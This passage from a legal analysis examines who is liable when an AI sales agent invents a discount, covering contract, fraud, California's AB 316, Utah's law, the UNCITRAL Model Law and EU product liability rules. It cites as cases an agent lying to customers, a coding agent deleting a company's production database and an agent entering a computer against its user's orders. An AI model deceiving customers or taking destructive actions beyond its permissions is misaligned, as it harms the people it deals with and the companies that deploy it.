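| Breach of contract | It charged more than the agreed price | $120 | Proving what the agent offered |
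| Canceling the sale for misrepresentation | A material false statement led her to buy, even if it was innocent | $400, if she returns the filter | She has to act promptly |
| Negligent misrepresentation | It was careless about what its agent told her | Her financial loss | The company was careful, and some states limit this claim to certain businesses |
| Product liability | The product was defective | Usually compensation for injury or damage to other property | She only lost money |
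| Fraud | Knowledge or recklessness | Her loss, and perhaps punitive damages | Nobody had that state of mind |

Contract law therefore gives her most of what she needs. Negligence and product liability, which people often suggest as substitutes for fraud, offer little help with a $120 overcharge because both mainly cover physical harm. They would help much more if the agent had falsely told her that the filter removed lead and her child had become ill. She could then seek large damages without proving that anyone lied on purpose.

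Even then, a developer might answer her claim by arguing that nobody could have foreseen how the model would arrive at that particular falsehood. The Institute for Law & AI's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that courts should be skeptical of this defense, because AI systems are opaque partly because of developers' choices. It proposes relaxing the foreseeability requirement for plaintiffs when courts decide whether a developer owed them a duty of care. According to Gervais and Nay, the old view of software as information or a service, rather than a product, is also weakening.

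These claims compensate people who sue, but they do little to deter a company whose customers rarely notice. Suppose 100 people buy filters after hearing about the false discount, and each pays $120 too much. If only ten complain and get their money back, the company refunds $1,200 and keeps $10,800. Punitive damages and criminal penalties exist largely for situations like this. Fraud law can provide them in the first two versions. They seem unnecessary in the third, because the weekly checks should catch the problem and a company that kept the money after that would no longer be innocent.

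The gap matters more for the company that never tested its agent or listened to a call. Its conduct may not have been reckless enough for fraud, which could let it keep most of the $10,800. A regulator or state attorney general could still pursue it under a consumer protection law that doesn't require intent, but only if they found out and thought the case worth bringing.

It also matters more for strangers. The woman can sue over a price because she bought something, but the software maintainer in AISI's test had no contract with anyone. If an agent had tricked him into paying the company running it, he could probably recover the money as a mistaken payment. If it had tricked him into paying someone else, he might be left with a negligence claim for a purely financial loss, which American courts often reject.

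## What new statutes add, and what they leave out

The careful filter company would probably defeat a fraud claim because nobody there meant to deceive anyone. California's new AI liability statute, AB 316, wouldn't change that result. It bars one defense, but the woman would still have to prove her case. Several other new laws also make it harder to blame the software, but they do little about intent and rarely give anyone a new right to sue.

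### California takes away an excuse

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added one section to the state's Civil Code. When a plaintiff sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed her, the defendant may not assert as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the ...". The law took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

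The law is certainly narrow, because hardly anyone had tried the defense it bars. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), a staff analysis, found no defendant who had succeeded with that defense. It gave one example of an attempt, Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot. Supporters wanted to settle the question before a court decided it wrongly. One sponsor, the Organization for Social Media Safety, argued that the state couldn't wait decades while companies tested new theories in court.

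Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the bill's aim but feared that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this. The final law lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defense, offer evidence on causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else shares the fault.

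Suppose the woman lives in Sacramento and sues the filter company under California law. AB 316 rules out treating the act as the agent's alone. It doesn't settle whether the act was the company's or the developer's, so each can still blame the other. It also doesn't broaden the wording of any other statute.

The company can still argue that nobody there knew about the discount. AB 316 doesn't bar that argument, because it denies knowledge, which a fraud plaintiff has to prove. The law also creates no new right to sue and sets no damages. If she sues for negligence instead, she still has to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness cost her $120.

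The defense that AB 316 bars is hard to separate from the ones it permits. The company can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen an invented discount after 2,000 clean test calls, and much of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same. AB 316 also probably doesn't affect claims under federal statutes such as the TCPA, since a state legislature can't decide which defenses a federal law allows.

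### Utah's rule for consumer cases

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a similar rule for every statute that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. A business accused of breaking one of them can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act".

That seems to fit the invented discount, since the agent made the false statement. The filter company couldn't blame the agent, but it could still reply that it knew nothing about the offer. Utah's main consumer statute lists false claims of a price advantage as deceptive when the supplier makes them "knowingly or intentionally", so the state might have to rely on the statute's more general ban on deceptive practices.

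Utah's rule also covers fewer kinds of software than California's, because it applies only to AI "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". That includes the filter company's phone agent but probably not a billing agent that silently charges a card twice, although the customer loses money either way. California's definition would cover both.

Utah does require a business to tell a customer whether she is dealing with AI if she clearly asks, a duty that federal robocall law lacks. The Division can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order it to pay the money it received through the violation to the people it injured. A business is safe from enforcement over disclosure if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the conversation. But the woman would have had to think to ask, and people who are fooled by a voice have little reason to.

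### An international rule for contracts

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) gives the most direct answer to the question of whose act it was. It adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published the text with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it.

Article 7 sets out the attribution rule in steps:

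1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on how to attribute an automated system's actions, their agreement governs.
2. If they haven't, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. A surprising result isn't enough on its own to escape attribution.
4. Other law decides what follows from attribution, including who is liable.

The second step can be difficult when several companies are involved. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits and who benefited from the action. An action can be attributed to a person who didn't know about it, so the 30 percent discount is attributed to the filter company whether or not its managers knew.

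Under Article 8, an optional provision, the other side can't rely on an agent's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A first-time discount of 30 percent is ordinary, so the woman could hold the company to $280. She would have a harder time holding it to the offer if the agent had offered her the filter for a dollar.

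Article 8 would also help the customer whose own agent orders twelve lamps instead of two. American law on electronic contracts has a special rule for a customer's typing errors but none for her agent's mistakes. Under Article 8, she could escape the order if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and the shop should have noticed. The test resembles the one the dissenting judge preferred in the Singapore cryptocurrency case, because both depend partly on what a reasonable trader would have known.

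The Model Law's drafters considered adding a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to infer a person's knowledge or intent from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it to work. They dropped the idea and left the matter to judges because contract law has too many different mental-state requirements. That may be sensible for contracts, where a party can often win without proving what anyone knew, but it leaves courts without guidance on fraud. The Model Law also doesn't cover a user's claim against the company that supplied the agent.

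No country seems to have enacted it yet, and the status table that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on September 1 has no column for it. Countries may still adopt it, since more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, and a new Commonwealth text is meant to spread the later model laws.

### What Europe withdrew and what it kept

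The European Union tried to write liability rules specifically for AI. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have required member states to change their national laws. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal's two main tools would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused the harm unless the defendant proved otherwise, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

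Both tools would have helped a victim who couldn't see inside the software, but they would have done little to help the woman in a claim against the careful filter company, because she would still have had to show that the company was at fault.

The proposal stalled while the EU finished its AI Act. In September 2024 a study for the Parliament recommended extending the proposal to more systems. But in February 2025 the Commission announced it would drop the proposal, citing "No foreseeable agreement", as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reported. In May the Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October.

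The EU still has an older and more general law, its 1985 product liability rules, which make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) extends those rules to software and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Its preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. The directive goes further than AB 316 because it identifies whom the victim can sue and doesn't require her to prove negligence.

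The new rules also make defects easier to prove. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, a court may presume a defect after an obvious malfunction. It may also presume a defect or causation if the technical evidence is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her account is likely. For defective products, these presumptions preserve part of what the withdrawn directive would have provided.

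But the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and lost data. It leaves out what lawyers call pure economic loss, so no one could use it to recover an overcharge of $120. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, so a business like PocketOS, whose production database a coding agent deleted, couldn't claim for the loss. If an agent falsely told a family that a filter removed lead and their child became ill, the developer might be liable, though it could argue that the directive doesn't treat information as a product.

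Member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt the rules. By August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, and eight other countries had published bills. Pinsent Masons notes that the old directive will still govern products that companies put on the market before the deadline, so courts may not decide many cases about AI under the new one for some time.

### Laws aimed at the largest developers

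Three states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws are mainly about preventing disasters, and they require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws establishes who is legally responsible for the calls or sales an AI agent makes.

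SB 53 comes closest to covering the filter case. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft if a human did it, "including theft by false pretense". Charging someone $400 after promising a price of $280 at least resembles that crime. But the definition covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A $120 overcharge would have to affect over eight million customers to cause that much damage.

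These laws might still help a plaintiff indirectly. If a developer's published safety documents described its models inventing offers to please customers, she could use the documents to show that the developer knew of the danger. The filter company has no duties under these laws because it only bought an agent.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed bills on AI calls, fraud and liability, but none of those described here appears to have passed. The QUIET Act's disclosure rule for robocallers would fill a gap, but the bill had not received a hearing by May 2026.

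The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise the penalties for people who use AI to commit crimes such as wire fraud. A man who sends an agent to phone retired people and collect their card numbers would face a heavier sentence, but existing law already covers him. Heavier sentences don't help when no person intended the agent's lie. The bill leaves open the harder problem of deciding when an agent's falsehood is fraud at all.

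The more ambitious AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it, so the filter company might not be liable. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish enough information about those tools.

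Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again.

### A state law that Washington may displace

States have been much more active. In 2025 state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, and by summer 38 states had adopted about 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Many dealt with subjects other than agents, such as deepfakes and government use of AI. Still, a company whose agent serves customers nationwide could face many different rules.

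President Trump responded to state AI laws in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. It also told officials to consider withholding some federal grants from states with such laws. The FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state standards, and the FTC was to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws. The order called for a bill to set a single national policy, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

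The order can't repeal AB 316. Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution, but a president's instructions to officials don't have that effect unless Congress has given him the power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order and argues that regulators can't override state AI laws either.

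I think the group is right about the president but somewhat too sweeping about regulators. A regulator can sometimes override state law when it acts within powers that Congress gave it. The FCC and FTC would have to identify such a power, and since *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself whether it exists. The TCPA would be an awkward source for that power because it expressly preserves stricter state rules on calls within a state.

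Congress could block state AI laws, which the order can't do. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block some of these laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) calls it the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would also require audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

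According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft would preempt state laws on AI development. A developer could argue that these include AB 316, which applies to people who "developed" AI. The filter company only used AI, so its argument would be weaker. If AB 316 were preempted, the woman would lose little, because the defense it bars had never succeeded under ordinary tort law. Preempting laws on the use of AI as well could do more damage in Utah, where customers might lose a disclosure requirement that no federal law replaces.

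State statutes that don't mention AI are probably safer from being overridden by federal law. It would be hard to argue that a federal law against special AI rules overrides Texas's ban on false price reductions, because that ban applies to human salesmen too. This gives legislators a practical reason to amend general laws where they can.

The midterm elections haven't settled whether a federal standard will replace state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Companies therefore have to comply with state laws that may not last, and people who rely on those laws may lose their protection during a dispute.

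### Slow legislatures and definitions that age

Preemption aside, the usual argument against relying on legislatures is that they act slowly and their definitions go out of date. In the famous cases about older technologies, Congress took a little over seven years on average to respond to the Supreme Court. When it does act, it may write a definition that becomes outdated, like the autodialer definition that let Facebook win in *Duguid*.

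California's AB 316 passed the Assembly by 70 votes to 1 in May 2025, and the governor signed it that October. It moved quickly partly because it changed so little. The EU's liability proposal would have changed more, and it failed after three years. Two examples don't prove much, but they fit the longer history. A legislature can apparently remove an unpopular defense in a few months, but deciding who pays for an AI system's mistakes divides industries and takes much longer.

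Definitions in new statutes can change quickly, as they did in Utah. Utah Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024) covered AI that "interacts with a person" and produces unscripted, humanlike output with little oversight. The state repealed that section in May 2025, a year after it took effect, moved the subject to a new chapter, and amended that chapter's definitions in 2026. This is arguably a strength, since legislators corrected their work without waiting for a lawsuit, but businesses trying to comply had to keep checking whether the law still covered their software.

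Broader drafting can avoid much of this. The E-SIGN Act's definition of an "electronic agent" dates from 2000, and Baker McKenzie still considers it wide enough for modern AI agents. UNCITRAL deliberately left the fashionable term "smart contracts" out of its Model Law, which refers instead to systems that can act without a person's review, whether or not they are deterministic. AB 316 likewise refers to systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer how to produce outputs. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, predicted that it "will hold up as the technology continues to evolve" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). She may be right, but E-SIGN's 26 years in use are better evidence for broad drafting than her prediction is.

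The harm a broad definition of AI can do depends on how the statute uses it. AB 316's definition probably covers email spam filters, but this is harmless because their makers lose only a bad defense. If a legislature used the same definition to require licenses or warnings, it would burden a great deal of harmless software. The disclosure rules the FCC proposed in 2024 had this problem because they defined AI-generated calls so broadly. A legislature can define AI broadly when it removes a defense or attributes an act, but it needs to be more careful when it imposes new duties.

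Good drafting also can't settle a policy question that legislators have avoided. They could write a definition of AI that lasted fifty years and still not decide whether a company should be punished for a lie that nobody at the company intended. Proposals to identify an agent's owner through a public register don't answer that question either.

### Gaps and the statutes that would close them

| Gap | Statute that would close it | Status |
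|---|---|---|
| A company blames the AI's autonomy | California's AB 316; Utah's rule for consumer statutes | In force in those states |
| Nobody is sure who is bound by an agent's contract | UNCITRAL Model Law, Article 7 | No known enactment |
| A customer's own agent orders the wrong thing | UNCITRAL Model Law, Article 8, in some cases | Optional, with no known enactment |
| An agent lies and no human had the intent that fraud requires | None | The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would only raise penalties |
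| The deployer and the developer blame each other | None for ordinary overcharges | The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective products |
| A defective agent causes injury, but nobody was careless | EU Directive 2024/2853 | Member states must adopt it by December 9, 2026 |
| A defective agent causes only a financial loss | None; the EU directive excludes it | Contract or consumer law may help |
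| A caller doesn't reveal that it is AI | Utah's law, if the customer asks; the QUIET Act for robocalls | Utah's is in force; the federal bill is pending |
| People can't sue over some unwanted sales texts under the TCPA | State laws, such as those of Indiana and Wisconsin | In force for numbers on state do-not-call lists |
| A consumer's AI assistant risks robocall damages for phoning a business | None | The FCC could exempt some calls to cellphones |
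| An agent enters a computer against its user's orders | None | Courts haven't settled who is liable under the CFAA |
| The FTC can't easily obtain refunds | S. 4311 | Pending |
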